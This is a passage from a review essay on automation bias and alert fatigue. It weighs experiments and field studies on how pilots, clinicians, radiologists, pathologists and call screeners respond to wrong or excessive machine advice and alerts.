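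That is the highest rate in this literature, and it comes from the alert that pilots have the most reason to obey. Ignoring a real fire could destroy the aircraft, so a pilot might accept many needless shutdowns to avoid one such mistake. That risk would justify acting quickly, but it doesn't explain why pilots acted on a message that none of the five other available indicators supported. Aviation Today suggested that the pilots may have doubted themselves, since a pilot who has not followed events closely may assume he missed something before he suspects a programming error.

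In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) pooled the available comparisons in medicine and estimated that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with working without it. This is a relative increase, not the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow. If clinicians working alone got 30% of a set of cases wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 38%. Individual experiments can show larger effects. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants with incorrect drug alerts made 28.7% more omission errors and 56.9% more commission errors than they did with no alerts.

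Writers on AI in radiology most often quote figures from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Sánchez (2026) appraises the experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, after seeing a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up these ratings. The first ten were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

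| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but it did not halve the problem or the work of catching it. The radiologists never rated these images without a suggestion, so the drop in correct ratings combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit from right ones. If inexperienced readers would have rated 50% of the images correctly on their own, only about half of their 60-point drop would be harm from wrong suggestions. Sánchez adds that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. He reads the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, not as an estimate of how often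 it misleads them at work.

A 2026 study by Taib and colleagues, also in Sánchez's review, did include unaided readings and measured omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while the researchers tracked their eyes. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Their gaze behaviour changed only when the prompts were incorrect. This suggests that the AI's errors affected how the readers searched the image as well as what they concluded, which fits Skitka's account better than pure discounting does. The study can't give a reliable rate for ordinary screening because it had only ten readers and its cases were chosen to contain many AI errors.

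Some doctors who match a wrong AI suggestion are not following it, because the same case can lead both the software and the doctor to the same mistake. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, compared consultations with and without visible suggestions. When doctors saw an incorrect suggestion, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). In the other group, the software generated suggestions but did not show them, and doctors still matched its wrong ones in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). By simple subtraction, displaying the suggestion accounts for about 17 of the 57 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be considerably larger or smaller.

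Most reported acceptance rates have no such correction. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, an October 2026 pilot study, 34 clinicians, mostly nurses, accepted 374 of 748 incorrect recommendations, or 50%. They rejected only 16% of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a lower figure for electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

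### Wrong advice, or wrong advice from a machine?

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered how to evaluate AI output critically, which should have made them harder to mislead. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and were free to consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unmodified recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

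Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from graded the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. Physicians given unmodified advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Half the cases in the second group had sound advice, so if the errors did no harm in those cases, the loss on the three altered cases was about twice the average differences.

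Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the trial shows the effect of misinformation rather than a bias towards machines, because physicians will make worse diagnoses when any credible source gives them false information. To show that the machine mattered, the trial would have needed another group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook.

They are right about what the trial can establish, and experiments that varied the source of the advice support them. In a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by similar amounts whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which people received a numeric prediction about teachers from either an algorithm or a human expert.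 Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the three, and in the third, where they were civil servants, they were less likely to follow it.

Following wrong advice against the available evidence is a commission error whether or not people trust machines more than they trust other people. The resulting misdiagnoses happen either way, and one faulty system can give the same wrong advice to every doctor in a hospital. The comparison between machines and people matters more for training. If doctors treat a machine's advice much as they would a colleague's, a course on the special dangers of machines may address the wrong habit.

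Misinformation is also a poor explanation for the cockpit results. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not always right, so they only had to look at the gauges to tell whether the aid was wrong.

A more serious gap in the physicians' trial is that every physician had AI advice, so nobody knows how they would have done alone. If unaided physicians would have diagnosed 76% of these cases correctly, the group with planted errors did no worse overall than it would have without the AI. The trial shows that accurate advice leads to better diagnoses than partly inaccurate advice, but not how much of the difference is harm caused by the planted errors.

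### Call screeners who overrode the score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, revealed how experienced staff treat wrong scores in real cases. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from public records. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

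Some of the database queries behind the score wrongly returned zeros, so the score on the screen was sometimes too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did.

The workers were good at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory label about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when the label appeared. The workers seem to have noticed real risk, since in the same band of displayed scores, investigators went on to provide services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others.

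Workers did less well with wrong flags. They investigated 57% of the cases that should not have had the mandatory label, compared with 66% of all cases with the label and about 45% of cases overall. Workers were more likely to override the label when it was wrong, as De-Arteaga and colleagues emphasise, but the difference was modest.

The 57% isn't an error rate, because a family just below the threshold may well need a visit, and the approval rule also pushed workers towards investigating. The fairest comparison would be with the same cases without the label, but that can't be made from the county's records. Before the county introduced the tool, workers investigated 58% of cases that would have correctly qualified for the label. Wrongly labelled cases had lower true scores, so a rate of 57% suggests that the label still had some influence.

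After the tool was introduced, the workers' decisions followed its score more closely, so they had not simply ignored it. They investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the label. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two main reasons why the workers resisted the tool's errors. Workers could open the underlying records, which still held the history that the faulty queries had turned into zeros. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records, a skill that staff hired later may lack. The researchers could not test either explanation, because every worker in the data had both advantages.

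### Why the rates differ so much

Where researchers measured the same error without the machine, or can reasonably assume a value for it, the machine's share can be separated from the total:

| People and machine error | With the machine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Students, event not announced | 41% missed | 3% missed |
| Students, wrong instruction | 65% followed | 0% (assumed) |
| NHS readers, cancer not flagged | 61% missed | 29% missed |
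| Primary care doctors, wrong suggestion | 57% gave the same diagnosis | 40% gave the same diagnosis |

The machine adds between 17 and 65 percentage points to the error rate, and it adds the most in the easiest task. Anyone who looks at a gauge can read it, so the aid caused almost every error in the simulator. Diagnosis is hard enough that doctors make many of the same mistakes without help. People may therefore accept wrong advice at a high rate because they trust the machine too much or because the case is difficult, and the acceptance rates for nurses and for electrocardiograms do not show which.

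Access to contrary evidence helps, but it isn't sufficient. The call screeners had records that contradicted the faulty scores, and they often acted on those records. The students had perfect evidence a few centimetres from the aid's message and mostly did not use it. They were also steering the whole time and had practised for ten minutes, whereas the screeners were doing a job they already knew. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had no second source, only the image they were interpreting.

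People probably also follow wrong alerts partly because the machine has usually been right. The students' aid gave correct instructions about 94% of the time, and the first ten suggestions the radiologists saw were all correct, so both groups had some reason to follow the advice. But a good record can't be the whole explanation, because the nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations from a system that was wrong in 52% of their decisions.

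The consequences of a mistake also differ between studies. A pilot who ignores a fire warning could lose the aircraft, but a radiologist's mistake in an experiment doesn't harm a patient. Researchers have rarely varied these conditions one at a time, so comparing rates across studies can't show how much each condition affects them. Experience is a partial exception, because Dratsch and colleagues gave novices and experts the same images and the same wrong suggestions. Even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

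## How do workload and time pressure change reliance?

Workload is one of the few conditions that researchers have deliberately varied while keeping the machine the same. People who also have manual tasks to do check an automated task less often and miss more of its failures. The evidence on time pressure is more mixed.

### Attention moves to the manual tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments in which 40 people worked at a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the first, participants did three tasks at once, steering and managing fuel by hand while catching the system malfunctions that the monitoring software missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions that the software detected was constant, either low or high. For the others, it alternated between low and high every ten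 minutes.

Participants whose software had constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose software alternated in reliability caught 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people caught nearly all the missed malfunctions whether or not the software's reliability varied. The malfunctions were therefore easy enough for anyone attending to them to see.

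The usual explanation is that attention is limited and people direct it to the tasks where neglect shows first. An aircraft drifts off course within seconds if nobody steers it, but a monitored system usually keeps working unwatched. Under load, people therefore shift attention from the automated task to the manual ones. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) gave attention a central role in both complacency and automation bias, which they regarded as overlapping. They also concluded that complacency affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

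People may also monitor an unreliable aid less closely if it is predictably unreliable, since some of the participants whose software had constant reliability had the low level throughout. Changes in reliability seem to have kept people watching.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) directly varied the difficulty of the manual task. Twelve student pilots used a joystick to hold a cursor inside a rectangle while they watched a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. An alert that was right 75% of the time helped them spot these conflicts. The pilots took longer to respond to conflicts when the cursor was less stable, partly because the instructions gave the cursor task slightly more weight than the traffic task.

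In a second experiment, Wickens and Colcombe lowered the alert's threshold, so its simplest version missed four of 46 conflicts instead of ten. Pilots steered better, even though the alert gave more false alarms. This fits the attention account, because pilots who trust the alert to catch conflicts can go longer without checking the traffic display. The researchers also tried an alert with a middle level for uncertain cases. In the first experiment, this version sped up responses when steering was easy and slowed them when steering was hard, so pilots may have needed spare attention to use the extra detail.

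When people pay less attention to an automated task, their other work does not always improve. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, for example, the monitoring aid did not improve students' steering.

Real systems usually fail much less often than the ones in these experiments. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested people on automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. When people did complex monitoring alongside other tasks, more of them caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten. When they did only the complex monitoring, they caught it equally well in both periods. But detection also declined over the session in a simple monitoring task, which is very unlikely to have overloaded anyone. Monotony may therefore reduce attention much as other work does, so a reviewer with a light, dull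 queue isn't necessarily safe from complacency.

### How good does an aid have to be?

If people keep using an aid because they are busy, a bad enough aid should leave them worse off than no aid. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled experiments that compared people with and without an imperfect aid, and estimated that aids stop helping when they are right less than about 70% of the time. The standard error was 14 percentage points, so a rough 95% interval runs from 43% to 97%, which includes the accuracy of almost any aid an institution would consider buying. Designers often treat 70% as a minimum standard despite this uncertainty.

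Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) reworked the earlier analysis more formally in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, and got a similar answer. They wanted to know whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more air traffic controllers. From 12 studies, they estimated the crossover point at 65%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 72%. The agreement is only weak confirmation because the two analyses aren't independent.

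Newer laboratory work is consistent with both estimates but does not narrow them much. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved people's ability to tell signals from non-signals. The crossover could lie anywhere between 60% and 85%, though an aid that doesn't help isn't necessarily harmful.

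Wickens and Dixon included only experiments in which participants could see all the raw data the aid used, so they could have ignored a poor aid and done as well as they would have alone, but people often don't ignore it. According to Wickens and Colcombe, people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has dropped below about 75%, even when they would do better without it. Heavy workload gives them a reason to, because following the aid leaves more attention for other tasks. If those tasks matter enough, this could be a reasonable tradeoff even when performance on the aided task suffers.

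Access to the raw data also determines how accurate an aid must be to help. Suppose a bank's fraud analyst can read a customer's full payment history and judges 90% of a balanced set of cases correctly without an aid. An aid that is right 65% of the time would help her little and may distract her. If she can't see the history and has to guess, she will be right about half the time, and copying the same aid's answers would raise her accuracy to 65%. A fixed rule that aids must be at least 70% accurate would reject this one even though it helps her. But without the history she can't catch the aid's mistakes, so her review adds nothing to its output.

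Reliability in these analyses is the share of all items that the machine classifies correctly, including harmless items it leaves unflagged. When real problems are rare, a machine can therefore be more than 70% reliable even if most of its alerts are wrong. The machine in the first section's queue of 100,000 items classified 95% of them correctly, but only 8.3% of its alerts were right. A machine that never raised an alert would classify 99.5% of the items correctly.

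Rein and colleagues had this problem with the aircraft software, which met their 65% threshold when they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly left unflagged, but fell short when they counted none. They also looked for a minimum precision, which would be more useful to someone who reviews alerts, but found no dependable relationship between precision and benefit in the 12 studies.

### When the check itself is hard

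When reviewers have other tasks, each check of the automated one takes attention away from the rest. Some checks are also difficult in themselves. A pilot can verify a warning by glancing at a gauge, while a doctor who wants to verify a suggested diagnosis may have to repeat most of the reasoning that led to it, and may still be unsure afterwards.

This would explain why Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people doing a single task. They suggested that the common factor was the complexity of verification rather than the number of tasks. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion from Lyell and colleagues' 2017 experiment on electronic prescribing.

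The suggestion is plausible, but comparing existing studies can't establish it, because tasks that are hard to verify are usually also hard to do, and people would make more mistakes in them even without a machine. The randomised annotation experiment in the first section provides better evidence. In it, people were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when making the correction took more effort. However, they may have noticed errors without bothering to fix them.

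The share of alerts that reviewers can check depends on both their workload and how long each check takes. If a proper check takes five minutes and deciding without one takes ten seconds, the reviewers who have 53 seconds per alert can check about 15% of their alerts. They must decide the rest on the alert alone or on a quick impression. If a better screen brought the relevant records together and cut the check to two and a half minutes, they could check 31%. Doubling the staff instead would raise the share to 33%. Making checks easier can therefore help almost as much as hiring, and it would also help a reviewer who has plenty of time but finds the checks difficult. Explanations of the machine's output are one attempt to make checking easier, and a later section examines whether they do.

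The extra checks are useful only if reviewers direct them at the alerts most likely to be incorrect. A reviewer who checks 31% of alerts at random will still decide about 69% of the incorrect ones without checking them.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure on 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task on the same images with the help of an AI system. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

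The AI was a working cell detector, trained on one set of breast cancer images. It was highly accurate on about half of the study's images and made substantial errors on the others, so the researchers could use its own errors as the wrong advice.

The AI reduced the average error in participants' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points under the countdown.

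To count cases of automation bias, the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with the AI (6.8%), the AI was wrong and so was a participant who had been correct without it. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies reported rates of 6% to 11% on a similar measure.

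These rates are lower than those in the previous section, where people followed between a quarter and nearly all of the wrong alerts, but they can't be compared directly because the denominators differ. The 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right and all those in which the participant was initially wrong, and in neither case could the AI have overturned a correct estimate. A comparable rate would divide 38 by the number of assessments in which the participant was initially right and the AI was wrong. That rate would be 19% if there were 200 such assessments and 38% if there were 100.

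Participants crossed the 25% line to the AI's side only 67 times, and 29 of those moves were correct. By that count, the AI's influence did slightly more harm than good, although it made the average estimate more accurate. Both can be true because an estimate that moves from 60% to 45% when the truth is 40% becomes much more accurate without crossing the line. A small move across the line, such as from 24% to 26%, can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

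Some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI. Pathologists disagree widely on tumour cell percentages, and a person who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, will seldom give the same number. Near the 25% line, that variation is enough to reverse an answer. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the AI to show how often this happens.

There were 19 reversals out of 280 both with and without the countdown. With so few cases, the experiment might have produced equal counts even if time pressure had halved the true rate or nearly doubled it.

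Reversals made under time pressure were an average of 27.8 points from the truth, compared with 19.4 without time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as more severe automation bias, though they had too few cases for a formal test. If the cases are treated as independent, the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance.

They have firmer evidence that participants leaned more on the AI when the clock was running. They scored reliance with a variant of weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1:

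reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

where the bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. The score has a flaw, though. A pathologist who first says 20%, sees advice of 40% and then says 10% has moved away from the advice, yet she scores 0.25. Ordinary variation between two estimates therefore counts as reliance, and people in a hurry may vary more.

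In a regression, which does take direction into account, participants also appeared to rely more on the AI under the countdown. The weight of their own first estimate in their final estimate was 0.57 without the countdown and 0.50 with it, while the weight of the AI's estimate was 0.41 without it and 0.48 with it.

Relying more on the AI under time pressure may have been the right response. The countdown made people's unaided estimates less accurate but didn't affect the AI's, so it made sense to give the AI's estimates more weight. Evidence of overreliance would have to show that participants increased that weight by more than their own loss of accuracy justified.

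Earlier experiments found opposite effects of time pressure on reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which people depended more on automation when time was short, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they depended on it less. The difference may come from how long the advice takes to read compared with doing the task. People in a hurry can save time by copying advice that is quick to read when the task is slow, or by ignoring advice that is slow to interpret when the task is quick.

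The ten-second countdown also only partly reproduces the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of samples waiting. A pathologist with a backlog can hurry through easy samples and spend longer on a difficult one, but a countdown on each image prevents this.

### When looking rarely is the right choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers inferring complacency from missed failures. A person who has several things to watch can't watch all of them all the time, so they will miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly. If a system rarely fails, the best policy may be to check it only occasionally. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often people should check the system and then show that they check it less often.

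Suppose a faulty reading appears once every five minutes on average and stays on the screen for ten seconds. A person who glances at the display every 30 seconds will catch a third of the faults, about the same as the 33% that Parasuraman and colleagues found when the software's reliability was constant. Each glance has a one-in-30 chance of revealing a fault. If every glance slightly worsens the steering, glancing is worthwhile only if catching a fault is worth more than the steering lost over 30 glances. If faults appear once every 50 minutes, catching one has to be worth more than the steering lost over 300 glances. A person who catches 33% of faults, or even none, could therefore be making a sensible decision.

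The objection also explains why participants caught nearly every failure when monitoring was their only task, since checking the software took no attention away from other work. The contrast between constant and alternating software is harder to explain. Some participants with constant software had low reliability throughout and others had high reliability, so as a group they probably faced about as many failures as the participants with alternating software, yet they caught far fewer. A defender of optimal sampling could answer that people should watch a system more closely when its reliability keeps changing.

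In Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, detection declined even on the simple task, which is harder to explain as a calculated saving of attention. The longer a system runs without a fault, the more reason people have to think it reliable and check it less often. But they gain little by checking less if the task leaves them with attention to spare. The decline therefore looks more like failing vigilance.

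In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) modeled a flight simulation with one automated task to work out how often people should check it. They assigned a penalty to each pattern of attention and calculated which pattern had the lowest penalty. That pattern was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability did not justify checking less often in this simulation.

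Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from earlier work. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than the others did, so optimal sampling doesn't explain their poor monitoring. But they became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson concluded was inconsistent with complacency, because growing trust in the automation should have made them less efficient. The participants may instead have been slow to learn how to divide their attention. If so, more practice would help, contrary to Parasuraman and Manzey's view that simple practice does not overcome the problem.

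## What happens when alerts are many and real problems are few?

When alerts are many and mostly false, people usually ignore them rather than accept them. Doctors dismiss most of the drug warnings they see, and students in laboratory experiments respond more slowly or less often to an alarm that is often wrong. But people also confirm many wrong alerts when an item is hard to judge, and probably when confirming is the quickest way to clear the screen. People miss a larger share of real problems when those problems are rare, with or without a machine.

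### The cry-wolf effect

People respond less to an alarm that is often false, which human factors researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured this effect in 138 undergraduates, who worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate the alarms were true, a pattern known as *probability matching*. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

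Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true and she answers a random 75% of them, she makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If she answered every alarm, she would be right 75% of the time. When only 25% are true, she does best by ignoring them all. If one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other, that can change whether answering all or none is better, but one of the two still does at least as well as any random mixture.

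A person who can tell real alarms from false ones will respond at the same rate as someone who is guessing, but with good reason. As the section on measurement explained, the response rate alone can't show whether people are guessing or judging.

People can also sometimes check an alarm instead of simply obeying or ignoring it. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer cite earlier experiments in which people who could see the underlying data checked most of the alarms from an unreliable system. The cry-wolf effect is probably strongest where checking is slow or impossible.

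### How false alarms affect trust in silence

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006; journal version 2007) compared the effects of false alarms and misses in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while checking whether a gauge, made deliberately hard to read, had left its permitted range. It did so in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the other 40 trials, so 56% of its alerts were right. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but caught only eight of the 40 failures. The researchers told students which kind of mistake their alarm would make.

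| Alarm | Time to respond to a failure | d′ for detecting failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

The response times for the three groups with an alarm include only failures that the alarm announced. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to those as fast as students with the perfect one, so misses had no visible effect on compliance. Students with many false alarms were slower than students with no alarm, and worse at telling failures from normal readings. They could have done as well as the students without one by ignoring the alarm and reading the gauge.

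The students followed 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones. They responded to about 67% of all alarms, not far above the 56% that were true. This looks like loose probability matching, but the students were clearly judging individual alarms as well.

False alarms also made students rely less on the alarm's silence. Students knew that this alarm never missed a failure, so they didn't need to look at the gauge until it sounded. Yet they followed the moving target less accurately than students with the perfect alarm, even in trials where nothing was wrong and the alarm stayed silent. Dixon and colleagues suggest that the frequent alarms may have disrupted concentration, or that people notice false alarms easily and come to distrust the whole system. Students may also have checked the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster, which would be a sensible habit rather than distrust,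 although their responses were no quicker.

With only eight students per group, the exact figures are uncertain. Each imperfect alarm also made only one kind of mistake, which real alarms seldom do. The digit experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, described in the first section, used cues that made both kinds and found the same asymmetry between false alarms and misses. The two behaviours are therefore distinct but not independent.

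Frequent false alarms can make busy people slower to check for a problem and more likely to miss it. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges for system failures. Eye tracking showed that when pilots were busy inspecting a target, those with a perfect alarm looked at the gauges 4.5 seconds after it sounded. Those whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds, almost as long as the 19 seconds that pilots with no alarm took to notice a failure. This group detected 42% of failures under this workload, compared with 92% for pilots with no alarm. When the workload was light, every group detected every failure.

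Three false alarms in the session were enough to produce this delay. During quiet periods, the same pilots spent 11% of their time looking at the gauges, about twice as much as pilots with the perfect alarm. The imperfect alarm had also missed one failure, so some of that looking was justified.

People who distrust alerts can become more likely to check them when the stakes seem higher. Wiczorek and Meyer gave 72 students a version of the digit task in which they could give up two points to see a blurred image again. A correct answer added ten points and a wrong one subtracted ten, so a second look improved the expected score only if it raised the chance of being right by more than ten percentage points. The researchers described the task to some students as cancer screening and to others as sorting two types of tissue. With cues that were prone to false alarms, students in the "cancer" group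 looked again most often, after both "target" and "no target" cues. In the "tissue" group, the same cues led to the fewest second looks. The payoffs were the same for both groups, so the difference came from the description alone.

### A million reminders in New York clinics

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians' software showed them 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the 4,227 reminders and almost none of the 966 drug warnings they received each year.

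Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. *Cognitive overload* means that clinicians have too much information and too little time or attention to pick out the useful alerts. If this is the cause, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts should accept alerts less often. *Desensitisation* means that people stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often, in which case acceptance of a new alert should start high and then decline.

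The evidence fit the overload explanation better, though only in part. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, while the others accepted 26.7%. About 26% of reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the reminder for the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats.

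If getting more reminders causes clinicians to accept each one less often, adding reminders can reduce the total number accepted. Going from 3.2 to 4.2 reminders per visit would give clinicians 31% more to consider, but they would accept each one 30% less often, so the total accepted would fall by about 8%.

The causation could run the other way, however. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians without changing how many reminders anyone received. A reminder about an overdue vaccination may well reappear until someone gives the vaccine, so a clinician who ignores reminders could end up with more of them and more repeats. Differences between patients could also explain some of the pattern, as one result suggests. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted *more* reminders, which Ancker and colleagues attribute to some unmeasured characteristic of the clinicians' patients.

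Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts. But the number of visits in a year depends heavily on how many hours a clinician works, so this doesn't show that being busy is harmless. The records had no data on interruptions or time pressure during a visit.

The test of desensitisation covered only six new reminders, because no others ran long enough and reached enough clinicians to analyse. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one of them, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Ancker and colleagues cite a study with the opposite result, in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

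Doctors describe something like desensitisation. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some said they read an alert properly the first time, then afterwards recognised it by its title, colour or layout and clicked it away. One compared the work to "whack-a-mole". Some became more careful after making a mistake or changing roles, then slipped back into the habit.

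These accounts don't necessarily contradict the New York data. If a doctor used to read alerts before overriding them and now overrides them unread, her acceptance rate stays the same, but she would miss an alert that flagged a real problem. This loss of attention doesn't show up in logs of accepted and overridden alerts, and interviews can't establish how often it leads to an error.

### Why clinicians override so many drug alerts

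In studies covered by a 2006 review that Ancker and colleagues cite, clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. At the New York clinics, the rate was above 99%. As discussed in the section on measurement, many of these overrides are correct, such as when a doctor renews a drug combination that the patient already takes without trouble.

Repeated alerts also inflate the override rate. Nearly a third of the drug alerts at the New York clinics were repeats, and clinicians who overrode an alert the first time overrode later repeats 99.9% of the time. They may have been clicking without thinking, or they may have been sticking to a sound decision, since a doctor who has judged an interaction acceptable for a patient has little reason to decide differently a month later.

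Still, it is hard to believe that more than 99% of overrides were right. Suppose 5% of a clinician's 966 yearly drug alerts, or about 48, called for a change of prescription. Physicians accepted about 0.2%, or two a year. Some may have dealt with the risk in other ways, such as ordering a blood test, but the study did not review individual cases. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, experts reviewed charts to identify inappropriate overrides. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time.

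That is better evidence of harm from volume than the override rate. The 2006 review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. But a hospital with few alerts could still have mostly useless ones, so comparing totals is weak evidence of how volume affects a particular reviewer.

Radiologists, too, dismiss prompts that would have helped. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software prompts them by marking suspicious areas on mammograms. Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty dismissing breast CAD* describes research by Nishikawa in which the software made about two incorrect marks per case on average. It raised radiologists' sensitivity only from 58% to 64%, and Nishikawa said they would have missed fewer cancers by heeding its correct marks more often. AHRQ PSNet's *Clinically missed cancer* (2015) cites a 2012 paper from his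 group, which reported that radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the prompts.

### Security operations centres

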